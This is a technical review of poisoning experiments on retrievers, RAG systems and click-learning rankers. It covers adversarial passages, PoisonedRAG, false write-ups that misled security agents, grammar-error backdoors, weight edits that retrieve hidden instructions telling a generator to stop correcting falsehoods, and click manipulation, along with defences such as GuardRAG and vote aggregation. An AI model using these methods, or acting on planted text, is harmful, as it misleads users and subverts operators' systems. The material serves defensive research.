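None of this theory covers corpus poisoning, which works without changing what the model has learned. If a planted document matches a query closely enough, all 24 encoders may vote for it. Researchers have attacked frozen retrievers directly to measure how often such documents succeed.

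## Poisoning experiments on frozen retrievers with open document collections

Freezing a model's weights does not prevent corpus poisoning. A planted document changes an answer only if the retriever returns it for the target question and the generator then adopts its claim. If the retriever returns the document 90% of the time and the generator adopts its claim in half of those cases, the attack succeeds 45% of the time. Many experiments measure only retrieval, so their success rates don't show how many answers would have changed.

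### Passages tuned to one encoder

Early attacks on search models edited a passage to raise its rank for one question or a handful. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, wanted a few passages that a retriever would return for many questions, including ones the attacker had never seen. Their program started from an ordinary passage and replaced fragments of words. It used the encoder's gradients, which estimate how each replacement would change the score, to look for the passage with the highest average similarity to a set Q of sample questions:

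p = the passage that maximises (1/|Q|) Σ sim(E(q), E(p)), summed over all q in Q.

The researchers grouped similar questions and made one passage per group to cover more subjects. The attack requires access to the encoder's weights but does not change them.

Zhong and colleagues counted an attack as successful when at least one planted passage appeared in the top 20 results for a new question. Against Contriever, an encoder trained without labelled examples, one passage succeeded on 84.2% of test questions from Natural Questions, a standard question-answering dataset, and 50 passages succeeded on 99.4%. Encoders trained on labelled pairs of questions and passages were harder to attack. Fifty passages succeeded on 18.8% to 80.9% of questions, depending on the encoder, but 500 succeeded on at least half for every encoder. Even 500 passages made up less than 0.02% of the corpus. The passages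 also worked in collections the attacker had not prepared for. Those made for Contriever with Natural Questions succeeded on 94.1% of questions about financial documents.

Most of these passages were gibberish, which a simple filter could detect and few readers would believe. When Zhong and colleagues forced each passage to begin with a conspiracy slogan, the success rate of ten passages against Contriever fell from 98.1% to 59.6%. That rate is still high for a readable message, but it measures only whether the slogan appeared in the results.

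### From retrieval to changed answers

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tested both conditions together by running 13 attacks on RAG systems. A language model judged whether each response was the one the attacker wanted, either a chosen wrong answer or a refusal. PoisonedRAG, one of the best-known attacks, plants several passages that support the same wrong answer to a question. On Natural Questions, its simpler version produced the wrong answer for 62% of target questions. Retrieval was nearly perfect, with an F1 score of 0.96 out of 1, so most of the failures occurred in the generator.

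The same attack did much worse when the corpus contained more genuine evidence. Zhang and colleagues added passages with the correct answer to each dataset. In the medium-sized expansion of Natural Questions, the F1 score for PoisonedRAG halved to 0.48, and its success rate fell from 62% to 11%. The extra passages probably reduced success by displacing planted text from the results and contradicting any that remained. The success rate of CorruptRAG-AK, from a family of attacks optimised to make each planted text effective on its own, fell less, from 88% to 50%.

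The standard datasets therefore overstate the danger for well-documented facts. They may be more accurate for a flaw a vendor has just disclosed, because the corpus may hold only one genuine document about it.

### Newer encoders

Contriever and the other encoders in the 2023 experiments are small by current standards, and many newer encoders start from large language models (LLMs). In *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) used an improved version of the 2023 method to attack six LLM-based encoders and two older designs, Contriever and BGE-M3. The attacker knew all the weights and planted 50 passages in collections of millions. The table gives the percentage of new questions for which at least one planted passage reached the top 20. MS MARCO is a collection of web search questions, and HotpotQA's questions require information from several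 documents.

| Encoder | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 94.8 | 89.3 | 99.5 |
| BGE-M3 | 21.2 | 6.1 | 55.0 |
| Linq | 14.8 | 0.7 | 43.8 |
| ReasonEmbed | 11.9 | 10.1 | 24.1 |
| DIVER | 20.7 | 8.4 | 13.5 |
| Qwen3 | 5.2 | 0.3 | 11.0 |
| ReasonIR | 3.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| GTE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Part of the gap comes from how Contriever scores documents. It uses the dot product, which is the product of the two vectors' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. An attacker can therefore raise a passage's score on many questions at once by making its vector longer, without bringing its meaning closer to any of them. Cosine similarity prevents this because it ignores length. Larger encoders may also be harder to attack. On HotpotQA, the success rate fell from 25.1% for the smallest Qwen3 encoder (0.6 billion parameters) to 11.0% for the largest (8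 billion).

GTE's zeros are harder to interpret. The white-box attack, which Li and colleagues describe as a worst case, used only one search method and passages of 50 tokens (words or parts of words), so its failure does not prove that no effective passage exists. GTE's developers have not published its training details, so Li and colleagues could not determine why it resisted the attack. The test also required each passage to work for a whole group of questions, which is harder than targeting a single question.

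Even so, the table suggests that an operator who freezes a well-chosen encoder is much safer from this kind of attack than one who freezes Contriever. The encoders differ enough that upgrading once could protect the operator more than any schedule of later updates.

### Whether changing the encoder breaks the attack

A frozen public encoder gives attackers a stable target. If poisoned passages optimised for one encoder fail on another, changing the encoder should make those already in the corpus ineffective.

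The transfer experiments support this. Li and colleagues planted passages made for each of their eight encoders in the corpora of all the others, and the success rate was below 1% for every pairing on all three datasets. Even Contriever, the easiest target in the white-box tests, almost never returned passages made for other encoders. In 2023, Zhong and colleagues had found no transfer between different families of encoders and success rates below 0.5% between similar ones. Their passages failed to transfer even between Contriever and a version of it further trained on MS MARCO, which is the closest of these tests to retraining.

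However, training on a large labelled dataset changes an encoder far more than training on a day's clicks would. Neither group compared successive versions of an encoder that learns continually. An update that barely changes the scores of genuine documents will probably barely change the scores of planted ones. Methods that avoid re-encoding the corpus, such as MURR, may preserve the attack, because a planted passage would keep its old vector and new questions would get vectors close to those the old encoder would have given them.

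Attackers can also adapt to encoder updates. If the operator switches to another public encoder, attackers can download it and run the optimisation again. If the new weights are private, attackers can train a substitute that imitates the encoder. Li and colleagues did not test this approach, but they identify it as an open threat. Attackers can instead prepare for several encoders in advance.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Confundo*, tried this last approach. They trained a small language model to write short, fluent texts that scored well on three encoders and on word overlap with the question. The attacker could not see or query the target system. Retrievers not used in training, including an encoder, a BM25 system and a hybrid search engine, returned almost all of the texts. Texts optimized against a single encoder worked mainly on that encoder, so the variety in training seems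 to be why the texts worked on other retrievers. With one planted text per question and Llama3-8b as the generator, the system gave the attacker's wrong answer to 88% of questions about the Harry Potter books. With a range of other generators, the rate was between 86% and 92%.

Changing the encoder can make a poisoned passage ineffective if the passage exploits the quirks of one model, but it offers little protection against text that matches the question in ordinary meaning and wording.

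### Why plainly written falsehoods survive

An encoder learns which passages are relevant to a question, and a false passage can be as relevant as a true one. Suppose a genuine advisory lists a login bypass in Halden versions before 4.2, and a planted copy changes only the version number, to 4.0. Any encoder good enough to find the genuine advisory will give the copy almost the same score. Replacing the encoder or retraining it to judge relevance better does not help, because the planted copy is also relevant.

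The 2025 benchmark includes two versions of PoisonedRAG. In the simpler version, the attacker knows the target question but nothing about the encoder, and puts the question's wording into the planted text. In the white-box version, the attacker also uses the encoder's weights to improve the planted text. The two versions' success rates differed by at most three percentage points on each of the five standard datasets, and the simpler version did better on three of them. If access to the encoder adds so little, removing that access by changing the encoder should hinder this attacker only slightly.

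Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, also used plainly written falsehoods, in a neutral, encyclopedic style that repeated the question's wording. They tested all 432 combinations of their settings on 100 matched pairs of questions from HotpotQA and MS MARCO. Averaged over the other settings, planted text reached the results about 4 percentage points less often with a neural encoder than with BM25, which matches words, and 17 points less often with a retriever that follows links between documents. Passing five documents to the generator instead of two raised the rate by about 9 points, a larger effect than replacing BM25 with the encoder.

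The result is compatible with that of Zhong and colleagues, who found that planting 50 passages never worked against BM25, because the two attacks differed. Zhong and colleagues required each passage to match a large group of questions, and the best their method could find for BM25 was text such as the word "what" repeated 50 times. Pereira and colleagues wrote each passage for one question and included the question's words, which raises the passage's BM25 score.

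### Chunking, reranking and hybrid search

Most practical systems split documents into chunks before encoding them, and many use a reranker to choose among the results. Both steps can interfere with a planted document even when every model is frozen.

Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, compared a simple system with one that added chunking and reranking. They counted an attack as successful when the generated response matched the attacker's answer. Across three datasets and six generators, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 84–93% in the simple system to 12–17% with chunking and reranking. Splitting a document can separate the part that matches the question from the part that gives the false answer. With the smallest chunks, of 128 characters, the best chunk from a PoisonedRAG document typically kept only about a third of the whole document's similarity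 to the question.

Nie and colleagues then designed an attack for systems that chunk and rerank documents. The planted text consists of short passages that each make sense alone, and the attacker optimises them against a substitute reranker and several chunk sizes. The attack succeeded on 89% to 96% of target questions, compared with around 15% when the attacker optimised only for retrieval. This suggests that chunking and reranking protect a system largely when the attacker hasn't planned for them.

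Hu and colleagues found a much smaller effect from reranking. Their attack, Confundo, is also designed to account for chunking, and its success rate fell only from 88% to 78% when they added a reranker. The two results are compatible because Nie and colleagues added chunking and reranking together, so their large drop does not isolate the reranker's effect. Rerankers also favour passages that answer the question directly, and Confundo's short texts give direct but wrong answers.

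Hybrid search adds a keyword score to the vector score. In *Semantic Chameleon*, Thornton (2026) tested it on 67,941 documents from a question-and-answer site about computer security. Each attack planted one harmless-looking document and one with malicious instructions. Thornton counted "co-retrieval" when both appeared in the top five results for the target question. This happened in 19 of 50 attacks (38%) with vector search alone and in none with hybrid search, whether the vector score made up 30%, 50% or 70% of the total.

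Attackers who optimised for keywords as well as vectors achieved co-retrieval in all 25 trials. Thornton puts their success at 20% to 44%, compared with 38% for vector search, and concludes that hybrid search still makes attacks harder. These figures aren't comparable, because the 20% to 44% counts only attacks that were also stealthy, meaning that fewer than 30% of harmless questions retrieved the planted documents. By that measure, the original attack on vector search succeeded in only 6% of cases. The stronger attack was also tested on a sample of just 2,000 documents, where planted text has less competition. The experiment therefore shows that hybrid search stops attackers who ignore keywords, but gives little reason to expect it to stop those who optimise for them. Thornton recommends giving the vector score at most half the weight, but the stronger attack did best at those settings,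 with 36% and 44% success, against 20% when the vector score made up 70%.

The same study illustrates how much results depend on the generator and the definition of success. Thornton gave five generators the planted documents directly, in 15 scenarios each, and checked whether the output contained usable attack instructions. It did in 7 scenarios with GPT-5.3 (46.7%, 95% confidence interval about 21% to 73%) and in 14 with Llama 4 (93.3%, interval 68% to nearly 100%). The intervals are wide because there were so few scenarios. GPT-5.3 also ran at a different temperature (a setting for randomness) from the others.

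On a collection of Wikipedia articles, by contrast, Thornton reports that none of 25 attacks succeeded. The retriever returned the planted documents for the target question every time, but also for nearly all the harmless questions, so every attack failed the stealth test. An operator could notice such documents more easily, but they would reach more users until someone did. The failed attacks therefore do not mean that Wikipedia's content protected anyone from the planted text.

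Hybrid search and changing the encoder mostly stop the same kind of attack, in which a passage has an unusual vector but does not look like a natural answer to the question. They do not remove false passages that are written fluently.

### Poisoned Playbooks

In most of these experiments, a successful attack produces a wrong answer to a trivia question. *Poisoned Playbooks* (Park, Choi and Nam, 2026) studies security agents, language models that retrieve advice about software flaws and then use tools to investigate or exploit them. A false claim in that advice can cause an agent to run the wrong commands or dismiss a real flaw.

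The attacker in their study publishes a write-up on a public site such as GitHub, a blog or a forum, and waits for an agent to retrieve it. The attacker needs no access to the agent, its models or its private memory. The write-up contains no instructions to the agent. It looks like an ordinary account of how someone solved a security problem, but makes a false technical claim, often about how a library or database behaves. Each write-up took the researchers 30 to 60 minutes to write.

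Their test agent searched 8,651 security write-ups using both keywords and vectors. It worked on 11 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which players break into a deliberately vulnerable program. The researchers chose challenges documented mainly in Korean so there would be few competing accounts in English. They also tested claims about 11 real vulnerabilities, including Log4Shell, a widely known flaw from 2021, and others disclosed after the models' training data ended. They counted a claim as adopted if the agent's strategy depended on something found only in the poisoned write-up.

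Park and colleagues first gave the agent the write-up directly, along with the challenge materials, which removed retrieval from the test. In some challenges the agent rejected the write-up's false claim, while in others it abandoned the correct approach or explained why it could ignore a real flaw. They then compared models under "information monopoly", where no correct write-up competes with the poisoned one. Claude adopted the false claim in all 5 challenges tested, and GPT-5.3 and Gemini did so in all 9 of theirs. These results come from selected challenges under conditions that favour the attacker, so they don't estimate how often an agent would fail in ordinary use.

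In the full system, the researchers planted write-ups in a private copy of the knowledge base and withheld correct ones where necessary to give the planted ones a monopoly. The agent had to find the write-up itself and could use its tools. In the successful attacks, the planted document ranked at or near the top. When attacks failed, the agent had often retrieved the document but rejected its claim. In one challenge, the agent rejected a claim that all three model families had adopted in the earlier comparison, after finding code that contradicted it. In another, the agent adopted a claim about the behaviour of an outside component that it could not inspect.

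Park and colleagues explain this pattern with a three-level classification they call the Verification Boundary. Agents tend to reject claims they can check against local code or files. When the evidence is in the model's own knowledge, the outcome depends on the model. Agents consistently adopt claims they could refute only with information outside their reach. The researchers also tried telling the agent to verify claims and having it retrieve from several sources. Both helped when stronger evidence was available but were less effective when evidence was sparse, especially for zero-day flaws, which have no patch yet.

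The advisory tool's team needs a live index mainly for newly disclosed flaws, but a false write-up about one of these flaws has the least competition from other documents. A fixed snapshot would exclude both the false write-up and the genuine advisory.

The study also found a security disadvantage to freezing the generator. Claude Opus 4 adopted some false claims that the newer Opus 4.6 rejected, and Park and colleagues attribute the difference to the newer model's better knowledge or reasoning. A frozen generator's training data will cover a shrinking share of current products, so it will probably be unable to check more of the claims it retrieves. Replacing the generator does not solve the whole problem, since both versions adopted other false claims.

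### Defences that leave the encoder frozen

The operator can also act between retrieval and generation, without retraining anything. Several defences check the retrieved documents for signs of a coordinated attack. *GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) relies on the fact that planted passages tend to resemble each other. In 896 of 900 test cases, planted passages were closer on average to one another than to the genuine ones.

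GuardRAG retrieves ten documents instead of the usual five, removes near-duplicates and groups the rest by similarity. Every group of at least three documents receives a suspicion score:

suspicion = relevance to the question × log(group size + 1) ÷ average distance from the group's centre.

The defence then removes the group with the highest score and passes the remaining documents to the generator. If no group has three members, it removes nothing.

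Jiao and colleagues tested the defence with five planted passages per question and counted an attack as successful if the attacker's wrong answer appeared anywhere in the response. They used both versions of PoisonedRAG and another attack, PoisonCraft, on three datasets. Averaged over six generators, the success rates ranged from 0.8% to 16.2%. The defence also removed up to 10% of the genuine documents.

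These results depend on the attacker planting a group of passages. One or two are too few for GuardRAG to remove as a group, and both Confundo and *Poisoned Playbooks* used a single planted text per target. The scoring rule could also penalise legitimate passages that agree with each other. When a serious flaw becomes public, many sites publish similar summaries of the vendor's advisory. These summaries are relevant, numerous and close together, so they could receive a high suspicion score unless the duplicate filter merges them.

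Other defences have done worse against attacks designed for realistic systems. Nie and colleagues tested their chunk-aware attack against four defences, including one that also groups documents by similarity, and the attack still succeeded on 65% to 86% of target questions. In the 2025 benchmark, Zhang and colleagues found that methods for detecting planted text had little effect on most attacks. Methods that combined detection with changes to the prompt or the system did best, but stopped only some attacks.

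Robust aggregation limits the influence of each retrieved document, so the operator does not need to recognise a planted one. Nie and colleagues describe RobustRAG, a 2024 defence, as isolating the documents before combining the results. In a simple version, the generator answers the question separately from each of the k retrieved documents, and the system takes a vote. One planted document can then directly change only one answer, however persuasive its text.

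The guarantee follows from counting votes, as it did for temporal aggregation. If at most m of the k retrieved documents are planted, they add at most m votes for a wrong answer and displace at most m genuine documents. The correct answer therefore still wins the vote if it leads every other answer by more than m votes among the k − m highest-ranked genuine documents.

Suppose the advisory tool retrieves ten documents and its team wants protection against two planted ones. Of the eight highest-ranked genuine documents, five say that Halden 4.2 fixes the flaw, one says 4.1 and two give no answer. The correct answer leads by four votes, so two planted documents cannot change the result. Three might, because they could push out one of the five correct documents and add three votes for 4.1, tying the two answers at four votes each.

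The guarantee holds for any encoder, frozen or not, and any wording of the planted text. Its main assumption is the limit m, which the operator must enforce by some other means. In the tests of GuardRAG, attackers planted five passages per question, enough to fill all five places in a standard system. Answering from each document separately also makes it harder to handle questions that require facts from several documents, like those in HotpotQA.

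New flaws remain the hardest case because the vendor's advisory may be the only genuine document that answers the question. The correct answer then has one vote, so one planted document is enough to produce a tie and two can outvote it.

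## Poisoning experiments on retrievers and rankers that keep training

Attacks on a frozen retriever work through the text of planted documents. If the operator keeps training the model, attackers can also try to change which documents it treats as relevant by manipulating training pairs, clicks or, with enough access, the model's weights.

### How a planted pair creates a backdoor

Training raises a relevant document's score above those of non-relevant ones, using any feature that helps to tell them apart, including features that have nothing to do with meaning. A simplified scoring formula shows how attackers can exploit this:

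f(q, d) = m(q, d) + b · t(q) · t(d).

Here m is how well the document matches the question in meaning, t is 1 if a text contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't, and b is a weight that starts at zero. Suppose attackers contribute a pair in which the question and its relevant document contain the trigger, while the non-relevant document does not. A higher b then widens the gap between the two documents' scores, so training increases b. Each step is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the encoder assigns to the relevant document.

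Once the bonus b is large enough, a planted document containing the trigger can rank first for any question that also contains it. If the genuine document scores 6 for meaning and an unrelated planted one scores 2, the planted one ranks first when b exceeds 4. Questions without the trigger get no bonus, so ordinary tests don't reveal the problem. If the non-relevant document in the training example also contains the trigger, b adds the same amount to both scores, so raising it doesn't reduce the training loss. In a real encoder, the association is spread over many weights.

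### Grammar errors as a trigger

Long, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Whispers in Grammars*, used common grammar errors as the trigger. They inserted errors into both the question and the document in 20% of the training pairs. Each document still answered its question, so a reviewer who checked only for that would have found nothing wrong. They also added 10,000 passages containing grammar errors to a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages, a share of 0.048%. The attacker must contribute both training data and documents but needs no access to the model's weights.

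The researchers trained DPR, an encoder design from 2020, with and without the poisoned pairs. They counted an attack as successful if at least one planted passage appeared among the top results. The table gives percentages for the top five.

| Question set | Correct passage found, clean encoder | Correct passage found, backdoored encoder | Attack success, questions without errors | Attack success, questions with errors |
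|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 68.5 | 67.4 | 0.5 | 18.9 |
| WebQuestions | 59.5 | 59.7 | 0.3 | 12.5 |
| CuratedTREC | 69.9 | 68.9 | 0.4 | 8.8 |
| TriviaQA | 70.5 | 71.1 | 0.8 | 41.9 |
| SQuAD | 33.5 | 34.1 | 1.5 | 52.2 |

The first two columns of results show that the backdoor changed accuracy by only about one percentage point on questions without errors. An operator who tested a new encoder with this backdoor on such questions would probably approve it.

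The planted passages were random Wikipedia text with errors added, and no generator used them, so these rates measure only retrieval. They show that a planted passage need not be about the subject of the question. Film reviews with added errors worked about as well as Wikipedia text.

Poisoning 20% of the training data would take about 11,800 of the 58,900 pairs in Natural Questions, which would be hard to slip into a well-guarded dataset. In WebQuestions, which has only 2,400 training pairs, it would take 480. A specialist tool like the advisory search might train on a similarly small set.

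Attack success depended heavily on which non-relevant documents the encoder was trained on. Many developers use "hard negatives", passages that share words with the question but don't answer it, because these teach the encoder finer distinctions. On WebQuestions, adding hard negatives raised the backdoored encoder's accuracy from 51.1% to 59.7% and attack success from 3.5% to 12.5%. Training on hard negatives alone raised attack success to 59.9%, but planted passages then also appeared for 14.5% of questions without errors.

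Long and colleagues explain this in the same way as the cancellation in the formula above. The other negatives were passages relevant to other questions in the same training batch, some of which also contained errors. These discouraged the encoder from linking errors with errors. Hard negatives came mostly from clean text and had no such effect.

In a smaller test collection, paraphrasing the questions with ChatGPT beforehand reduced attack success from 6.6% to 0.1% without changing the encoder. The researchers doubt that operators would do this without knowing the trigger, and paraphrasing can change what a question means.

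These experiments trained each encoder once, so freezing it afterwards would preserve the backdoor. They don't measure how many poisoned updates an attacker would need against an encoder that keeps training.

### Editing the weights directly

An attacker who can alter the model itself doesn't need poisoned training pairs. In *DisarmRAG*, Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026) consider an operator who downloads a retriever from a public site such as Hugging Face without verifying it. The attacker has already edited the retriever so that certain questions retrieve hidden instructions telling the generator to stop correcting false information.

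The attacker's instructions address a weakness in ordinary corpus poisoning. When generators were told in the system prompt to check the retrieved text or use their own knowledge, the average success rate of earlier attacks fell from 82.3% to 22.3%. The attacker's instructions have little in common with the user's question, so an unmodified retriever would not normally return them.

To change the retriever, Dai and colleagues train a second network to produce a small edit to one of its weight matrices, W:

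W′ = W + UVᵀ,

where U and V have far fewer columns than W, which restricts the kinds of change the edit can make. The second network learns to change the results for the target questions while leaving other results nearly the same.

With GPT-4o mini as the generator, the attack succeeded on 94% of target questions from Natural Questions, 46 percentage points more than the best earlier attack. The edited retriever's scores on BEIR, a standard collection of search tests, differed from the original's by less than 1%. The attack also worked on an encoder from the GTE family. Another GTE encoder had resisted every planted passage in the tests by Li and colleagues, but resistance to planted text does not protect a model from someone who can edit its weights.

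This tampering test shows that good benchmark scores are weak evidence that a downloaded or newly updated model is safe. It didn't test live learning, so it doesn't show that clicks or new documents could produce such a precise edit.

### Rankers that learn from clicks

A ranker that learns from clicks influences its own future training data. It shows users a list of K documents chosen from L candidates, records their clicks, revises its estimates and uses the new estimates to choose the next list. A document that wrongly drops off the list therefore has few chances to recover.

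In two studies of online learning to rank, the attacker tries to promote a single target document. In *Adversarial Attacks on Online Learning to Rank with Stochastic Click Models* (Wang, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2023), the target must rank first, while in *Adversarial Attacks on Online Learning to Rank with Click Feedback* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), it only has to appear somewhere in the list. In both, an attack succeeds if the share of searches in which the target misses its required place shrinks toward zero as searches accumulate.

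Let C(T) be the number of clicks that an attacker changes during T searches. C(T) is sublinear if C(T)/T approaches zero as T grows, which means that the attacker interferes with a shrinking share of the traffic. This is possible because a good ranker quickly learns to stop showing documents that earn few clicks. The attacker has to suppress clicks on a rival document only when the ranker shows it, which happens less and less often.

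One attack on a ranker called BatchRank makes it appear, for a short period, that users click only on the target. The attacker then stops. BatchRank sorts documents into higher and lower groups and never reverses the decision, so the target keeps its place. The attack lasts for 16L ln T searches and costs at most K times that number of changed clicks. With 50 candidates and lists of five, the formula gives these values:

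| Total searches | Searches under attack | Most clicks changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | about 11,100 | about 55,300 |
| 100 million | about 14,700 | about 73,700 |

When traffic increases a hundredfold, the attacker needs only a third more resources. The result also agrees with the theory that a model that learns quickly and then settles is especially vulnerable to early poisoning.

The amount of manipulation an attack needs depends partly on how users behave. In a position-based click model, the chance of a click is the chance that a user looks at position k, written κ_k, multiplied by the document's attractiveness. In a cascade model, the user reads from the top, clicks on the first attractive document and stops. For each model, Zuo and colleagues derived an upper limit on the manipulation their attacks need. Both limits grow only with the logarithm of T, but the position-based limit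 contains an extra factor of 1/κ_K², where K is the last position in the list. If half of users look that far, the factor is 4, and if a tenth do, it is 100. Because these are upper limits, they don't prove that attacks need more manipulation under the position-based model.

The cascade model poses a different problem for attackers. If they delete a click, the ranker treats everything further down the list as read and rejected, which may include the target. Zuo and colleagues' attack therefore sometimes has to move a click instead of deleting it. They also devised an attack for rankers whose inner workings the attacker doesn't know. It requires altering more clicks, but works against any ranker that makes few enough mistakes in normal use.

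The simulations modeled position-based clicks over 100,000 rounds, first with 16 invented items and then with 100 films from the MovieLens dataset. The attack promoted its target about as often as a simpler strategy, but changed 50% fewer clicks with the invented items and 40% fewer with the films. A cruder strategy that suppressed clicks on every other item failed, even though the number of clicks it changed kept growing. Other items always have to fill the rest of the list, so the more successful attacks leave clicks on a few of them unchanged.

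Wang and colleagues also studied an attacker who changes the list that users see, for example through a malicious browser extension. The ranker then treats the resulting clicks as if users had seen its original list. In their simulation with position-based clicks, the attack took about 500 searches to make a ranker called TopRank rate the target best, but about 60,000 to do the same with BatchRank.

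These attacks are harder to carry out than the term "sublinear cost" may suggest, because both studies assume an attacker who sees every user's clicks and can alter them before they reach the ranker. A click farm can add false clicks but can't delete honest ones, so the results don't mean that a few fake accounts would be enough. The rankers are also much simpler than a neural encoder, since they mostly estimate how attractive each item is. Still, a ranker that never trains on clicks is immune to all the click attacks, which is the clearest advantage of freezing in any of these experiments.

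### Hostile members of a shared ranker

A more limited attacker controls some of the training participants but can't alter the others' clicks. Wang and Zuccon (2023), in *An Analysis of Untargeted Poisoning Attack and Defense Methods*, studied this kind of attack in federated learning, where several organisations train one ranker without sharing their searches. Each organisation trains a copy on its own users' clicks and sends the new weights to a server, which averages them and sends the averaged weights back.

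The simulation had ten organisations, of which one to four were hostile. Each organisation handled five searches per round, usually for 10,000 rounds. The hostile ones clicked irrelevant documents and ignored the most relevant, to make the ranker worse in general. The researchers measured ranking quality with nDCG@10, which is higher when the most relevant documents are near the top of the first ten results.

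The damage depended on how the honest users clicked. "Perfect" users clicked on every relevant document and nothing else, and the ranker trained on their clicks performed considerably worse only when many organisations were hostile. "Navigational" users usually stopped after finding something useful, and "informational" users clicked widely, including on 40% of the irrelevant documents they saw. With either of these groups, two hostile organisations were enough to affect the ranker significantly. Real clicks are also noisy, so the results for perfect users probably overstate how well a deployed ranker would withstand poisoning.

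Wang and Zuccon tested four defences that replace the server's simple average. Krum keeps only the set of weights closest to its neighbours. Multi-Krum averages several such sets. Trimmed Mean discards the highest and lowest values of each weight before averaging, and Median takes the middle value.

Krum helped against reversed clicks in most tests with at least two hostile organisations, but rarely in tests with only one. On the MSLR-WEB10k dataset, it did not help when four organisations were hostile and the honest users were informational. Trimmed Mean and Median also performed poorly in that setting. In practice, an organisation with unusual but honest searches can look much like a hostile one.

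One attack altered the attackers' weights directly, in a way designed for the defence in use. When the attackers had full knowledge of the other organisations' updates, it did more damage than reversing clicks did under the same defence. With three or four hostile organisations, it did about as well when they used only their own data. Another attack, which added small amounts of noise to the weights, was mostly less effective than reversing clicks.

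On MSLR-WEB10k, the Krum and Median defences lowered search quality even when there was no attack, although in their summary Wang and Zuccon warn about Krum and Trimmed Mean instead. Krum lowers quality because it discards nine of the ten organisations' updates in every round. Wang and Zuccon also gave the defences the true number of attackers, which a real operator wouldn't know.

### Making a model forget

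A neural network that trains on new material tends to get worse at what it learned before, even without an attacker. This is called catastrophic forgetting. Continual-learning methods limit it by penalising changes to important weights or by mixing in examples that resemble the old data. Attackers can try to defeat these protections by poisoning the new data.

In *PACOL*, Liu and Ditzler (2023) trained image classifiers on five tasks in turn and poisoned only the last two, to damage performance on the first. One dataset contained handwritten digits, rotated by a different amount in each task. The classifier used generative replay, which trains on artificial copies of old examples alongside the new ones. After clean training, it correctly classified 93.3% of images from the first task.

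The simplest attack added first-task images with wrong labels to the later tasks. When these images made up 1% of the data, accuracy on the first task fell to 49.6%, and at 5% it fell to 16.5%. Accuracy on the newest task stayed near 94% in both cases, so a check that used only recent data would have missed the damage.

PACOL, the attack the study is named after, keeps the correct labels and slightly changes the new task's images so that training on them alters the weights in roughly the same way as the false labels would. It was much weaker than the false labels. With full access to the model, it lowered first-task accuracy to 87.3% at a 1% share and 83.4% at 5%. On the harder photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset, a 5% share lowered accuracy only from 78.3% to 75.6%.

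PACOL was also much harder to detect than mislabelling. On part of the digit data, a distance filter with the largest budget tested found up to 98% of the mislabelled images but under 8% of PACOL's. So in these tests the attacker had to choose between doing a lot of damage and avoiding the filters.

*BrainWash* (Abbasi, Nooralinejad and colleagues, 2023) assumes an attacker who has the current weights and the next task's data, but no old data. The attacker uses the weights to reconstruct rough substitutes for the old images, then alters the new images so that training on them makes the model do badly on the old ones. An operator who sends every new version to users' laptops would be giving away the weights this attack needs.

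In one test, the researchers divided CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, into ten tasks. They protected the classifier with elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to important weights, and altered every image in the last task. The table shows the average drop in accuracy on the earlier tasks since the classifier first learned them. In the "cautious" version, the attacker also tries to preserve accuracy on the new task.

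| Images in the last task | Average loss on old tasks (points) | Accuracy on the new task (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 5.2 | 68.3 |
| Small random changes | 5.1 | 67.0 |
| Small cautious attack | 9.5 | 58.8 |
| Larger random changes | 12.2 | 57.5 |
| Larger cautious attack | 24.7 | 42.2 |

The attack caused more forgetting than random noise of the same strength, but even the cautious version visibly harmed performance on the new task. An operator who saw new-task accuracy drop from 68% to 42% would be unlikely to release the update. A stronger penalty on changes to old weights reduced the forgetting slightly but made the classifier worse overall.

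An operator can't use these percentages to estimate how much a text retriever would forget. Both studies used image classifiers. A retriever has no fixed set of classes to mislabel, and text doesn't allow the tiny changes an attacker can make to pixels. The same sequence of events could still occur, with poisoned examples about new products damaging the advisory tool's results for older Halden gateways. Only tests on the older products would reveal the damage.

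### Training a retriever to resist attacks

Further training can also work against the attacker. An operator who discovers a planted document can use it as the non-relevant document in a training example, so that training lowers its score relative to the genuine document. This is a form of adversarial training, in which a model learns from examples of attacks. A frozen encoder can't learn this way, so its operator has to delete or filter out the planted document.

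The grammar-error experiments give some evidence that the idea can work, although the researchers didn't test it as a defence. On WebQuestions, attack success fell from 50.1% to 10.3% when they left the poisoned passages in the negatives instead of removing them. Training on non-relevant passages that contained the trigger made the encoder much less likely to associate it with relevance.

In that comparison, the negatives contained the same kind of trigger as the attack. An operator who doesn't know the trigger can't deliberately prepare such examples, and training against grammar errors may not protect against a trigger that is a rare product name. Plain falsehoods are even harder to train against, because teaching an encoder to reject one false advisory doesn't necessarily teach it to recognise others.

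Adversarial training also needs labels, and attackers may try to supply false ones. If the advisory tool trains on users' reports of planted documents, an attacker could report the genuine Halden advisory as planted.

### Frozen and updating copies under the same attack

A fair test would start with two copies of one retriever, freeze one, let the other train on incoming data, and give the same attacker the same budget against both. None of the experiments above has this design.

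The closest experiment is a smaller test by Long and colleagues on Contriever, the encoder that proved very easy to attack with planted passages. They trained one copy for 1,000 steps with poisoned pairs and compared it with a clean copy on questions with grammar errors. The table gives the percentage of questions for which a planted passage appeared.

| Results examined | Clean Contriever | Backdoored Contriever |
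|---|---|---|
| Top 5 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Top 10 | 3.5 | 15.9 |
| Top 25 | 8.9 | 35.5 |

Poisoning the training data made the attack four to six times as successful. On questions without errors, the share of relevant passages that reached the top five fell only from 34.2% to 32.1%, so here too the backdoor did little damage that would reveal it. But the attacker had a larger poisoning budget against the second copy, because they could add training pairs as well as passages. The test also had only one round of training, with no drift and no new facts to learn, so it couldn't measure what the frozen copy would have lost by going out of date.

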